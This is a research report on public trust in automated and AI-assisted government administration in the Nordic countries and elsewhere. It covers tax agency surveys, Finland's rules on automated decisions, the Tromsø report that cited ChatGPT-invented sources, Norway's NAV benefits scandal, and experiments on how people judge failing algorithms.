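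The SOM Institute's ratings of the agency's work are similarly stable over a longer period. Holmberg and Weissenbilder report a balance of good over bad ratings between +51 and +58 in every survey from 2010 to 2025 except 2018, when it was +44. Most of that dip came from a rise in the share of people who gave no opinion, from 13% to 21%. Among people with an opinion, the balance fell from +61 to +57, which is within the margin of error. In 2025, 60% said the agency did its job well and 6% said it did badly. The Social Insurance Agency and the Employment Service were rated far lower in the same survey.

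The Finnish Tax Administration also gets good ratings. Its *A positive attitude toward taxes* (2025) reports on 1,000 telephone interviews from September and October 2025. Of those interviewed, 81% considered the agency's work reliable and 86% trusted that their own tax assessment was correct. A computer alone had probably produced most of those assessments, but the interviewers did not ask whether people knew this. Fewer, 66%, thought the agency worked and prepared its decisions openly.

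The Finnish tax agency noted that its ratings had held up while the image of the Finnish public sector had been worsening since 2021. The wider trend depends on the survey, though, as the OECD recorded a rise in Finns' trust in their civil service between 2023 and 2025. The Finnish and Swedish figures are not comparable because the questions and methods differ.

### Finland's tax decisions without a legal basis

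Millions of Finland's automated decisions lacked a proper legal basis. The constitution requires one for any use of public power, but parliament had never passed rules on automated decisions, which the Tax Administration and the social security agency, Kela, had introduced gradually. The Finnish chapter of a report by the Nordic Council of Ministers (2024) describes how the practice "quietly and stealthily" became part of everyday administration. The European Union's data protection regulation drew attention to the gap because it restricts automated decisions, and authorities need a law to be exempt.

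Three oversight bodies objected. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, called for general legislation in 2018 and 2019 and told the government to stop proposing separate rules for each field. In 2019 the Chancellor of Justice, who supervises the legality of official acts, opened an inquiry into Kela and raised the same problem. In November 2019 the deputy parliamentary ombudsman concluded that the Tax Administration's automated procedure was unlawful. The newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* reported that the tax authority's robot had taken too much money from people.

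The objections went beyond the computer's mistakes. Finnish officials are personally liable for what they do in office, both under criminal law and for damages, so if no official made a decision, it was unclear who would answer for it. People also did not know that a computer had decided their case, and it was uncertain whether they had enough protection against a wrong decision.

The agency kept automating decisions and reported millions of them for 2021. The government sent parliament a general bill on automated decisions in September 2022 and a separate one on tax and customs a month later. According to Finnish Customs, the general rules took effect on 1 May 2023, with a transition period until 31 October 2024. The Nordic Council of Ministers' report concludes that the new law legitimised what the agencies were already doing.

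The Tax Administration has run its attitude survey since 2013, so it could compare answers from before and after the ombudsman's decision. Its 2025 bulletin gives no figures for those years and says only that public attitudes remain almost unchanged.

### The conditions in the Finnish rules

Finland's Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex translation, 2003) now lets an authority decide a case by computer under several conditions. Officials must write the decision rules beforehand, based on the applicable law, which excludes machine learning. The case must also require no individual judgement, unless an official has already made that part of the assessment. A computer can check an age limit from a person's date of birth, but deciding whether somebody had a good excuse for missing a deadline normally requires individual judgement.

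The decision must state that a computer made it and where to find the document that put the system into use. The person must be able to request a correction free of charge, and a human must handle the request. This safeguard is not required if the computer grants what the person asked for and the decision affects nobody else.

A second law, on how public bodies manage information, requires an agency to document its decision rules, make sure they are lawful, test the system before using it, monitor it afterwards and correct any faults. The agency must also issue a formal decision to start using the system and tell the public about it. Officials therefore remain answerable for the rules and for supervising them, even though nobody signs each tax assessment. Denmark's poorly documented debt collection system, EFI, could not have met these conditions.

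Taxation has looser rules. Section 26f of the Act on Tax Procedure, also published by Finlex, lets a computer settle some objections, for example by accepting a new claim or new evidence from the taxpayer. If Aino objects because she forgot to claim her commuting costs, she may get her money without any official seeing the case. Objections that the agency does not accept in full go to a separate adjustment board. A computer may also refuse a request for more time to file a return.

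Experts had less opportunity to examine these exceptions. Parliament heard more than 60 expert opinions on the general bill and only 27 on the tax bill, although the tax bill allowed more automation. During the consultation, one respondent doubted that the exceptions met the conditions of European data protection law.

The Finnish rules also apply only to administrative decisions. They would probably not cover a machine-learning model that ranks companies for a later audit, because officials would carry out the audit and decide the outcome. The same goes for a model like the one the Swedish Social Insurance Agency used, since a human made the final decision. The Finnish ban on machine learning therefore does not cover the kind of system that has caused the most controversy over discrimination in the Nordic countries.

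Swedes seem to know little about how their Tax Agency checks people. Persson found that an unusually large share had no opinion about its control work, perhaps because they didn't know enough to judge it. Their trust in the agency is therefore unlikely to depend on whether they approve of how it selects cases.

### Did automation build the trust?

Sweden introduced pre-filled returns about 15 years before either of the two survey series began, so the surveys cannot show whether this, the biggest change, raised trust. They do cover later changes, such as monthly reporting by employers and the 2018 provision on automated decisions. The SOM balance was +52 in 2017, +54 in 2019 and +54 in 2025. If these changes affected trust, the effect was too small to detect or something else offset it.

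The SOM question can show changes in opinion, despite the flat line for the Tax Agency. The balance for the Swedish police fell from +44 in 2015 to +17 in 2016, and was back at +54 in 2021. The Tax Agency's balance also had room to rise, since about a fifth of respondents in most years said it did its job neither well nor badly.

Trust may have come first and made automation easier. The Finnish chapter of the Nordic report lists high social trust, a small population and a habit of self-service among the conditions that helped Finland digitise its administration. The Estonian chapter claims the reverse, that online tax returns gave people a positive attitude towards digital government, but it has no before-and-after figures. Both accounts could be partly right.

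The Dutch tax administration also sends out pre-filled returns, but its ratings still fell after the benefits scandal. Danish taxpayers receive pre-filled assessments too, and did so while their tax administration was collecting debts unlawfully and later valuing homes with faulty data. Pre-filled returns are therefore used both by agencies that have kept their reputation and by agencies that have damaged it.

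Simple service is a more plausible cause. In 2025, 72% of Swedes said their own experience of the Tax Agency mattered greatly for their trust in it, compared with 36% for what friends, family and colleagues said and 23% for the press. But people are poor judges of what influences them, and few like to admit that the news does. Only a quarter had contacted the agency by phone, letter, email or in person in the past year, although three quarters had visited its website.

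The 2025 results allow a rough test of whether better service raises trust. The share who found it easy to contact the agency rose from 60% to 69%, and the share of website visitors who found enough information there to settle their business rose from 70% to 77%. Trust rose by only 3 points, which is within the margin of error. The improvement in contact came from men, whose trust rose from 78% to 82%, while women's trust stayed at 81%. This is what one would expect if better service raises trust, but a 4-point change among about 600 men could easily be due to chance.

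Consistent treatment probably helps too. A computer applies the same limit to everybody's commuting costs, and Persson found no significant difference in trust between men and women or between age groups. But consistent rules can still affect groups unequally, as happened with the Swedish benefits model, and a breakdown by age and sex would not reveal whether people with a foreign background feel singled out. Tax refunds may also increase trust, since many people get one and it can feel like a gift even though it is their own money. Comparing trust between people who received refunds and people who had to pay more would show whether this matters.

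The type of mistake may matter most. Unlike the Dutch accusations of fraud, a wrong tax assessment usually involves a modest sum, and people can object for free. People can also disagree with the Swedish tax agency and still trust it. In 2025, 82% of respondents trusted the agency, but only 60% considered the official value of their property fair. Holmberg and Weissenbilder note that the tax agency gets far better ratings than several agencies that provide welfare. They mention as one possible explanation that the welfare agencies handle matters that attract publicity and can affect individuals severely, but they do not accept this as an excuse.

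None of these surveys can separate the effect of automation from the effects of good service, fair rules or a forgiving way of handling mistakes. The Finnish selection rules make a better test possible. A computer decides the claims of people slightly below the limit for a deduction, while an official examines the claims of people slightly above it, and the two groups should otherwise be very similar. The Tax Administration knows who is in each group and could ask them how much they trust it. If people whose claims an official examined trusted the agency less, even when the official accepted the claim, being checked would itself be reducing trust in the agency.

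## Invented sources in Tromsø and a Norwegian scandal without an algorithm

In 2025 the municipality of Tromsø, in northern Norway, published a case for closing schools that cited nonexistent research. It had used text from a language model without checking it properly. Unlike the computers at the Finnish and Swedish tax agencies, a language model does not apply rules that officials wrote. In 2019 Norway had a much more harmful scandal that involved no algorithm. The welfare agency NAV had misread European rules and demanded benefits back from people who were entitled to them, and courts had convicted some of them of fraud.

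### The Tromsø school report

Tromsø had to cut several hundred million kroner to avoid coming under state supervision. In 2021 its council had decided in principle to have fewer and larger schools. A project group began working out the details in January 2024, and on 18 February 2025 the municipality put a proposal to close eight schools out for public consultation. The evidence for the proposal was in a separate background report, Tromsø kommune's *Kunnskapsgrunnlag* (2025).

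Teacher education staff at the University of Tromsø planned to submit a response. They looked up the report's references, could not find several, and told the press. Giske, Skog and colleagues (2026) describe in *Skolen min* how their newspaper, iTromsø, then searched library databases and the national research register, and phoned researchers cited in the report. The researchers said the works and quotations did not exist. iTromsø published the story on 27 March, and the municipality admitted staff had used AI.

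The municipality hired the consulting and law firm PwC to investigate. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025) identifies seven invented sources, all in a chapter on research. One is a 2018 book on quality in schools, supposedly written by T. Nordahl and others and published by Cappelen Damm. Thomas Nordahl is a well-known Norwegian education researcher and Cappelen Damm is a real publisher, but the book does not exist.

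### Why the model invented them

According to PwC, staff had ChatGPT summarise a text on school size that they had written, then asked it for sources. The model had not used any publications to produce the summary, so it had none to cite and instead generated text that looked like sources.

References are easy to imitate because they follow a fixed pattern of surname, initial, year, title and publisher. A language model trained on many Norwegian reports learns which names and publishers tend to appear near "school quality". It can combine them into a convincing entry without any record of whether the book exists. In Digi.no's *Inga Strümke mener folk bruker kunstig intelligens feil*, the AI researcher Inga Strümke says language models are made to write good sentences, not to investigate reality. Models that can search the web invent sources less often, but they can still cite a real page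 that does not support the claim.

Checking for invented references takes little skill, because it means searching a library catalogue for each title. iTromsø's account mentions 18 references in the report, so at five minutes each the search would have taken an hour and a half. A careful reader would also open the works that exist to see whether they support the text, which takes longer.

iTromsø checked the report with ZeroGPT, a program that claims to detect AI writing. It found little AI-generated text, although chat logs later showed that much of the report came from ChatGPT. The newspaper then built its own detector, trained on Norwegian examples, and wrote only that passages *resembled* AI text.

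### Missed warnings

Before publication, a comment in the working draft asked whether AI had generated the sources, but nobody followed it up. The group started checking the reference list but did not finish. Managers moved the deadline forward by two days, and senior leaders received the documents on a Friday for a presentation the following Monday. PwC concluded that the leaders' review was too general to catch such errors.

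The project's risk register had 21 entries, including local opposition and a lack of time. AI was not among them, even though the notes from one project meeting recorded that the group had to be careful with it. The group had also encouraged its members to use AI to make the writing easier.

The municipality had adopted an AI policy on 2 September 2024, halfway through the project, so PwC was unsure whether it was in force when the group used ChatGPT. The policy told staff never to assume that AI text was correct, to label AI text that no person had reviewed, and to use only tools their manager had approved. PwC considered several of these rules sound. But the municipality had announced them in a short intranet item and offered no training, and the policy did not say which tools were acceptable.

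Tromsø had decided not to buy the paid version of Microsoft's Copilot for all staff because it judged that it was not mature enough as an organisation and lacked control over its information. Meanwhile, it paid for some employees' individual accounts with outside services such as ChatGPT, where it had even less control over what they shared. The project group mostly used private accounts.

### Did the invented research affect the proposal?

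PwC found no sign that it did. The invented sources concerned the link between school size and quality, and the council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted larger schools. This is convincing for the general direction, but the 2021 decision did not specify which schools should close, and PwC itself found it unclear what had determined the proposed list.

The chat logs raise further doubts. The municipality refused to release them, and iTromsø, the newspaper Nordlys and the broadcaster NRK appealed. After several months the state governor ruled that chat logs fall under the freedom-of-information law, and iTromsø received several hundred pages. Giske and colleagues report that the project leader had told ChatGPT *not* to check the quality of text and sources. According to one of the newspaper's headlines, the municipality had also asked the model which schools could be closed. This suggests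 that ChatGPT did more than summarise one text, though it does not prove that the group followed its answer.

The report also had faults unrelated to the invented sources. iTromsø counted 100 arithmetic errors in the documents and found pages copied from older reports without attribution.

### What happened next

The municipality stopped the consultation and withdrew the proposal. The director for education, Kari Henriksen, stepped down in April 2025. Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reports that she said a leader must take responsibility for errors in her area, and that she stayed on as an adviser. The municipal director, Stig Tore Johnsen, left at the end of September after new complaints from whistleblowers. iTromsø counts his departure among the results of its reporting, but by then the newspaper had also revealed nearly 300 possibly unlawful contracts worth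 more than 200 million kroner.

PwC recommended that Tromsø write an AI strategy, train its staff and have somebody properly check the text and references of any case that goes to consultation or to politicians. It also criticised letting staff use open, free services, and noted that the AI policy did not mention the laws on public administration, archives and access to documents. For other public bodies, the governor's ruling probably matters more than these recommendations, because it lets outsiders see what officials asked a model and what they did with the reply.

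PwC said that the errors may affect trust in the municipality, and iTromsø said that this way of using AI greatly weakens trust in public administration, but neither measured trust. Residents were angry before anyone knew about the invented sources, and at a public meeting in early March some turned their backs on the municipality's leaders. Even with surveys taken just before and just after 27 March, researchers would have had to separate the effect of the invented sources from the effect of two more weeks of argument about school closures.

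### Errors in other public bodies

*KI-skandalene avslører et større problem i offentlig sektor* (Nygård-Hansen, 2026) names Asker, near Oslo, as another municipality, besides Tromsø, that used AI in its casework without enough control. In Sweden, the deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, gave a speech in June 2025 that included a newspaper columnist's quotation invented by an AI tool. She apologised to the columnist. She was speaking as a party leader, so no agency had to answer for the mistake.

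Nygård-Hansen mainly argues that the public sector already makes serious mistakes and that people cause most of them. This is probably true, but people also still do most of the work. We can't tell from the total number of human errors whether AI makes casework better or worse, because that depends on how often people and AI make mistakes on the same task.

A Norwegian case from late 2026 was similar, though there is no suggestion that AI was involved. KS Konsulent, a consulting firm that advises municipalities, admitted leaving text from earlier reports in its analyses of other municipalities' schools, according to Holmquist (2026), in *Beklager feil i skolerapporter*. The firm rejected the label "copy consultants", promised better quality control and stood by its recommendations. A resident whose school may close has much the same complaint as in Tromsø, that nobody had looked closely at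 the school.

### NAV's misreading of European rules

The 2019 scandal at NAV, the agency behind the unused sick-leave model, concerned sickness benefit, a benefit for people caring for a sick relative, and work assessment allowance, which supports people too ill to work. Norwegian law generally required recipients to stay in Norway unless NAV approved a trip. But Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), and since June 2012 an EU social security regulation had given people the right to keep such benefits while staying in another EEA country.

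NAV kept applying the national rule. Suppose a woman received 20,000 kroner a month in work assessment allowance and spent three months in Spain without telling NAV. NAV would treat the stay as a breach and demand 60,000 kroner back, and it might report her to the police for hiding the trip. Under the European rules, she should have kept the benefit while she was away.

From 2017 the National Insurance Court, which hears appeals against NAV, ruled against the agency in several such cases. NAV did not change its practice until March 2019, and the public learned of the problem only on 28 October that year. The authorities then said that at least 48 people had been wrongly convicted, 36 of whom had been sentenced to prison, and that NAV had wrongly demanded repayment in about 2,400 cases. Both numbers grew as officials reviewed older cases. In July 2021 the Supreme Court acquitted a man who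 had been convicted over stays in Italy, and found that the practice had conflicted with European law even before 2012.

A government-appointed committee led by the law professor Finn Arnesen reported in August 2020 that prosecutors, judges, defence lawyers and legal scholars, as well as NAV, had overlooked the rules. Dutch courts had likewise upheld the harsh reading of the childcare benefits law.

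The NAV case is a useful control because it had many of the features people blame on algorithms. Thousands of people received the same wrong result and could not easily see the mistake, and the authorities were slow to correct it. Written guidance that every caseworker follows can spread an error as widely as a computer program can. Having a person make each decision did not help, because the caseworkers had all learned the same wrong rule.

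### Did trust in NAV fall?

In autumn 2025, 63% of respondents considered NAV a good service, according to the national citizen survey, *Innbyggerundersøkelsen 2026* (2026), published by DFØ, Norway's agency for public administration and financial management. That was slightly higher than in 2023 but the second-lowest result for any state service. The question was about the quality of the service rather than trust, and a result from six years after the scandal cannot show how people reacted to it.

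Ratings from just before and after October 2019 would also be hard to interpret. The pandemic reached Norway less than five months later, and NAV suddenly had to pay hundreds of thousands of laid-off workers. Their opinion of the agency would have depended on how quickly the money came. As in the Dutch and Swedish cases, a national survey would have reached very few victims. Even with 16,000 respondents, it would have included only about nine of the 2,400.

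### The 2026 citizen survey

About 16,000 people answered DFØ's survey in September and October 2025. Of these, 51% trusted the public administration, down from 62% in 2021 after two consecutive falls. With a sample this large, the margin of error is below one point, so chance does not explain the change. Trust in the government and in parliament rose after 2023, to 57% and 58%, but both remained below their 2021 levels.

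The OECD's 2025 figures for Norway, given earlier, match these exactly for the government, the police and the courts. The two sets probably come from the same interviews, so they are not separate confirmation. The OECD's series does include 2023, when trust in the Norwegian civil service was 54%. If DFØ's figure for that year was similar, roughly eight of the eleven points had already been lost by autumn 2023, a year and a half before the Tromsø story. In that case, the invented sources cannot be the main cause of the fall.

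The survey did ask about AI. Nese (2026), in *Folket har talt*, a DFØ presentation of the results, reports that three in ten people think AI systems in the public sector treat different groups fairly, while six in ten expect fair treatment themselves from public bodies. The two questions are not quite comparable, because one is about groups and the other about the respondent, and many people probably have no firm view of systems they have never knowingly encountered. A single measurement of opinion on AI also cannot explain a fall that began in 2021.

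Several other explanations fit better:

- **The pandemic.** As in many other countries, it had probably lifted trust in 2021, so some decline was likely.
- **A wider loss of trust.** The share who think other people can be trusted fell from 78% to 72% between 2021 and 2025.
- **Money.** The share who think public services are good value for what they pay fell from 62% to 54% over the same years, although it rose a little after 2023. Inflation and living costs were the most common worry in 2025.

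Worse service is a less likely cause. Satisfaction with state services rose by 4 points between 2023 and 2025, to 75%, and people rated their most recent contact with a service higher on all ten aspects the survey covered. Satisfaction with municipal services slipped by one point, to 68%. Norwegians seem to have become more doubtful about the administration in general, even though they were a little happier with the services they used.

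Trust in the government and parliament may have risen because Norway held a parliamentary election on 8 September 2025, as the survey was getting under way. Elections often raise trust in politicians for a time. The administration does not stand for election, so trust in it would rise less.

Only four in ten respondents thought that authorities base decisions on the best available knowledge, and three in ten that politicians take account of responses to public consultations. In Tromsø, some of the municipality's evidence was invented, and a consultation response exposed it. People who followed the story could have concluded that authorities use poor evidence or that responding to consultations makes a difference.

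The survey could detect only a large local effect. Tromsø has about 1.4% of Norway's population, so a proportional sample would include about 220 of its residents. The margin of error for a change between two samples of that size is about 9 percentage points. Finding out whether the invented sources reduced trust in the municipality would require a survey of Tromsø residents that asks about the municipality by name.

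## What experiments show about trust and failing algorithms

Surveys can show that trust fell after a scandal, but it takes an experiment to show how people would have reacted if a person had made the same mistake. Researchers randomly divide participants into groups, give each group a slightly different text and ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference between the texts is the cause.

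Many of these studies measure an effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. A *d* of 0.35, which is common here, means a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

### Failures that spread to other algorithms

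*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 American participants, that tested whether one algorithm's failure makes people expect others to fail. In one, 205 people read about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas cut from 56 hours a week to 32 after recalculating her needs in 2016. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut, as it really had, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person working for Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong.

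The table gives the average ratings from five of the studies.

| Case in the text | Participants | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Low-income benefits, nationally representative sample | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Benefit fraud, people with a technology background | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 403 | 5.28 | 4.39 |
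| Same study, text adds that states' algorithms differ | | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits | 304 | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| Same study, a person will make the next algorithm's final decisions | | 4.30 | |

In the representative sample, a failure in Britain's Universal Credit system affected what Americans expected of an algorithm in Arkansas. The effect was about as large among people with a background in technology as among those without one. In another study, knowledge of AI, measured with a 16-question test, also made no difference.

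Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as more similar to one another than humans are. When they asked 502 participants how similar the algorithms or people doing such work were, the average rating was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. The gap in expected failures almost disappeared when participants read that states hire different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common. If participants had simply disliked algorithms, this information should not have mattered so much. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of economic experiments since 2020, also challenges the simple view that people are generally averse to algorithms.

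Participants also said they would be less likely to use a service after an algorithm failed than after a person did. Among 201 people who had or were expecting a child, the average answer on whether they would apply for family benefits was 3.97 after an algorithm's failure and 2.93 after a person's, on a scale from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). The largest effect was on trust. In a study of 200 people, participants read about a failure in child abuse prevention at a county police department, then rated how much they would trust Rhode Island's police if they used an algorithm or a person for the work. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person (*d* = 1.13).

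Only part of this is spillover. The researchers estimated that expecting further mistakes accounted for about a quarter of the difference in trust and 24% to 30% of the drop in willingness to apply. The rest could reflect a dislike of algorithms deciding about benefits or child abuse at all. A group that read about no failure would have helped separate the two explanations, but in every comparison participants read that either an algorithm or a person had failed.

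The human comparison is also unusual because, in the texts, one person is to blame for errors that harmed many people. Large errors by human officials usually come from shared rules or training, as in the NAV scandal. Readers told about an error of that kind might expect the next caseworker to be as likely to fail as the next algorithm.

### Do officials check the algorithm?

In the study by Longoni and colleagues, promising that a person would make the final decision removed the extra suspicion of algorithms. The Swedish and Danish benefit authorities also defended their models by saying that a person makes the final decision. Whether this promise should reassure people depends on what officials do with an algorithm's advice.

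*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer even when other evidence contradicts it. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned.

In the first experiment, 605 citizens took the role of a decision-maker and received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment, with 904 citizens, gave the same result. It also varied the ethnic background of the person they were deciding about. Participants followed the advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm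 or an expert.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination, but they had not tested civil servants before it. Officials may already have differed from other citizens because of their training, or they may have answered carefully because they recognised a sensitive subject.

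The result also does not cover the conditions Dutch tax officials worked in, because the experiment gave participants evidence against the prediction and so a reason to reject it. The tax officials had only an unexplained risk rating.

### Who gets the blame

In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) tested whether people blame a public organisation less when an algorithm discriminates than when a human official does. The 2,483 participants in the Netherlands held the organisation no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated, but they held it more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had.

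The second finding gives agencies an awkward incentive to buy systems, since doing so may protect them from some of the blame. It also matters for the Danish cases, where private firms supplied the debt collection system and helped develop the fraud models. An agency still chooses the system it buys, and may understand it less well than one it built.

American experiments also suggest that using an algorithm does little to protect officials from blame. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) uses a story about a judge who puts a repeat drunk driver on probation. The driver then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decides alone, and in others the judge first gets advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The judge either follows advice to release the driver or goes against advice to jail him.

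Across two samples totaling 2,765 participants, people blamed a judge slightly more when an algorithm was involved. Compared with a judge who decided alone, blame was 9% higher if the judge had followed the algorithm and about 6% higher if the judge had rejected it. Blame did not differ significantly between judges advised by an algorithm and those advised by a probation officer. Participants also blamed the algorithm when the judge had followed it, but they did not blame the judge any less. A second study found no significant difference in blame between a judge who used an algorithm and one who decided alone, so the safest conclusion is that the algorithm made little difference.

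Other experiments, cited by Longoni and colleagues, seem to point the other way. People felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and they judged companies less harshly when an algorithm had caused the harm. These results need not conflict with the Dutch one, because people may be less angry at a machine, which has no prejudice in the ordinary sense, and still hold the public body that used it fully responsible.

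### Explanations as a repair

The Dutch court that struck down the fraud-detection system SyRI objected to its secrecy, and the government later opened a register of algorithms. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested whether this kind of openness makes decisions seem more trustworthy. It distinguished between access, which lets outsiders inspect the algorithm, and explanation, which tells the person affected why the algorithm reached its result.

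Participants read about either a refused visa application, where an official has little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where an official has much more. Explanation raised trust more than access did, and some of the gain extended to the human official who made the decision. But the effects differed between the two scenarios, so an explanation that works for a visa refusal may not work for a fraud investigation.

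Few people could judge an algorithm by reading its code, but a reason for a decision, such as "your bank statement is missing", gives them something to check or dispute. A public register mainly provides access to information about an algorithm, which may still help journalists and researchers find faults.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two later experiments with a mock version of a Dutch police system that gives people recommendations. In the first, 717 people received an explanation of the procedure, an explanation of the reasons, both or neither. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, tested explanations that tell people what to do to get the result they want. The paper concludes that people may respond to the effort of explaining, whatever the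 explanation contains.

That conclusion is worrying because, if any explanation works, an agency can raise trust with an empty one, whether or not it deserves that trust. A better experiment would test whether reading the reasons for a recommendation leads people to trust sound recommendations more than faulty ones, as it should.

Neither set of experiments followed people after a real failure. An explanation given with a decision may prevent distrust, but it may do much less to restore trust in someone who has already spent years disputing a false debt.

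### Gains from efficiency

Governments usually introduce AI by promising faster service. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this promise, and what happens when people also hear about the drawbacks, with about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three short descriptions in random order, about tax administration, welfare applications and decisions on bail. For each one, chance decided which version they saw:

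- officials do the work, as they do now;
- AI handles routine tasks, with clear benefits;
- the same benefits, plus a paragraph on one drawback: the state comes to depend on AI and loses its own expertise, people cannot fully contest its decisions, or nobody can properly see how it decides.

Participants then rated their trust in the government, including whether it acts in citizens' best interests and makes quick and good decisions. Average trust rose from 3.21 when officials did the work to 3.71 when AI brought benefits, a moderate gain of about a third of the typical spread of answers. All three drawbacks pushed trust below the level for officials alone, even though these participants had read about the same benefits.

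People's feeling of losing control over important decisions grew even when AI worked well. It rose by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale in the version that mentioned only benefits, and from 4.14 to about 5.4 in the versions that included drawbacks. In those versions, between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success", in which early gains encourage governments to use more AI until people notice what they have given up.

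The experiment measured how people reacted to different descriptions on the same day, but it did not follow their trust over time. A paragraph about dependence that alarms a participant reading it for the first time may not worry people who have received correct tax assessments for ten years. The Swedish Tax Agency's steady ratings suggest that long use of automation need not lead to the predicted decline, though few of its customers may have thought about the drawbacks.

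The gain in trust may also have little to do with AI. The version with officials described the present service, while the AI version described a better one. Participants might have responded as well to a promise of more staff and shorter queues. Comparing AI with an equally large improvement made by people would show how much of the gain depends on the technology.

### How much prior trust matters

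These experiments mostly compare people who were given different things to read. To test whether prior trust softens or worsens the reaction to a failure, researchers have to compare people who already trusted the institution to different degrees, and they can measure that trust but not assign it at random.

In *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters* (2022), Wenzelburger, König and colleagues surveyed 2,661 people in Germany. Half answered questions about an algorithm that predicts burglaries to guide police patrols, and half about one that predicts skin cancer. Each person saw randomly assigned examples in which the algorithm caught either about 10% or about 90% of the burglaries or cancers.

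This large difference in performance hardly affected support for using such algorithms. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support was 0.60 for the poor burglary algorithm and 0.63 for the good one. For skin cancer, it was 0.64 for the poor algorithm and 0.66 for the good one. Trust in the relevant institutions mattered more. Support was 0.11 to 0.17 higher among people with the most trust than among those with the least, after the researchers adjusted for age, education, fear of technology and other differences.

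That comparison uses the two ends of the trust scale, where few people are. The typical spread of trust in the policing group was 0.23, and a difference of that size went with only about 0.03 more support, the same as the effect of performance. The small effect of performance is therefore the more striking result. Wenzelburger and colleagues suggest that people don't know what a good detection rate would be, so they judge by what they do know, such as the police. Participants also had no reason to study the figures closely, and many spent little time on the introduction.

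The link between trust and support for the algorithm is a correlation. Trust in the police may lead people to support the algorithm, or both attitudes may come from a general confidence in authority. The trust score also combined several institutions, including parliament and the courts, so it did not separately measure trust in the body that would run the algorithm.

Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, tried to raise trust directly in two Belgian experiments with 891 and 597 participants. All participants read about three invented federal projects that would use AI to detect damaged roads, select tax returns for fraud checks and follow crowds at events through mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy. Some groups then read reassurances, for example that independent lawyers would supervise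 the projects, that the decisions would be fully explainable, that officials would review every result or that staff would check for discrimination.

The reassurances had almost no effect on trust in the projects, support for them or willingness to share data. People's existing views predicted their answers far better. Those who worried about privacy were more negative on all three measures, and those who trusted the government were more willing to share data. One participant wrote that automatic processes often "make you guilty until proven innocent" and described losing benefits because a computer had confused two dates.

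The promise of human review therefore did little in Belgium, although a similar promise removed the gap between algorithms and people in the American study. The two studies measured different things. Longoni and colleagues asked people who had just read about a failure how likely another mistake was, which human review directly affects. Kleizen and colleagues asked about trust in whole projects, including one that tracks phones, and human review does not make the tracking less intrusive.

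Kleizen and colleagues also interviewed government officials and people working at non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The officials emphasised the safeguards in their own projects, while the NGO staff judged projects by well-known breaches of trust elsewhere. If that is typical, a scandal elsewhere may harm a new project's reputation more than the project's own safeguards can repair.

### Buffer or amplifier?

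A smaller Belgian experiment comes closer to testing prior trust as a buffer. *Is everything under control?* first measured how much 402 adults in Flanders trusted the federal government. The participants then read about an invented platform through which authorities would exchange personal data, including data on benefits, property and contacts with the criminal justice system. One group read that a new project would give citizens control over their data. Another did an exercise in choosing what to share. A third did both.

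Prior trust made little difference in the group that got both the information and the exercise. All participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the platform would improve services. A typical difference in prior trust was associated with a difference of about 2 points in that group and about 10 points in each of the other groups. People with little trust reacted worst when they got only the information or only the exercise, while trusting people were at least as positive in the other groups as in the group that got both.

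People who could not see the whole arrangement, or could not control it, seem to have relied on their general opinion of the government. This is how buffering would work, since trusting people gave an unsettling list of data the benefit of the doubt. But the pattern comes from an exploratory analysis with about 134 people in each group, and the platform had not failed.

The second experiment in the American study of blame hints at the opposite pattern. Ozer and colleagues found that people who generally trust experts blamed the judge more for rejecting the algorithm's advice, while those with little trust in experts blamed the judge less. This resembles the backlash Brockner and colleagues found among committed employees and citizens, although the trust here was in experts, not in the judge.

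For *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, Schmager, Grøder and colleagues (2024) showed 20 people in Norway a prototype of a welfare service that uses AI and interviewed them about it. Most were positive, and the researchers name high trust in government as one of three reasons. Trust may help a Nordic agency introduce AI, but these participants were not reacting to a mistake.

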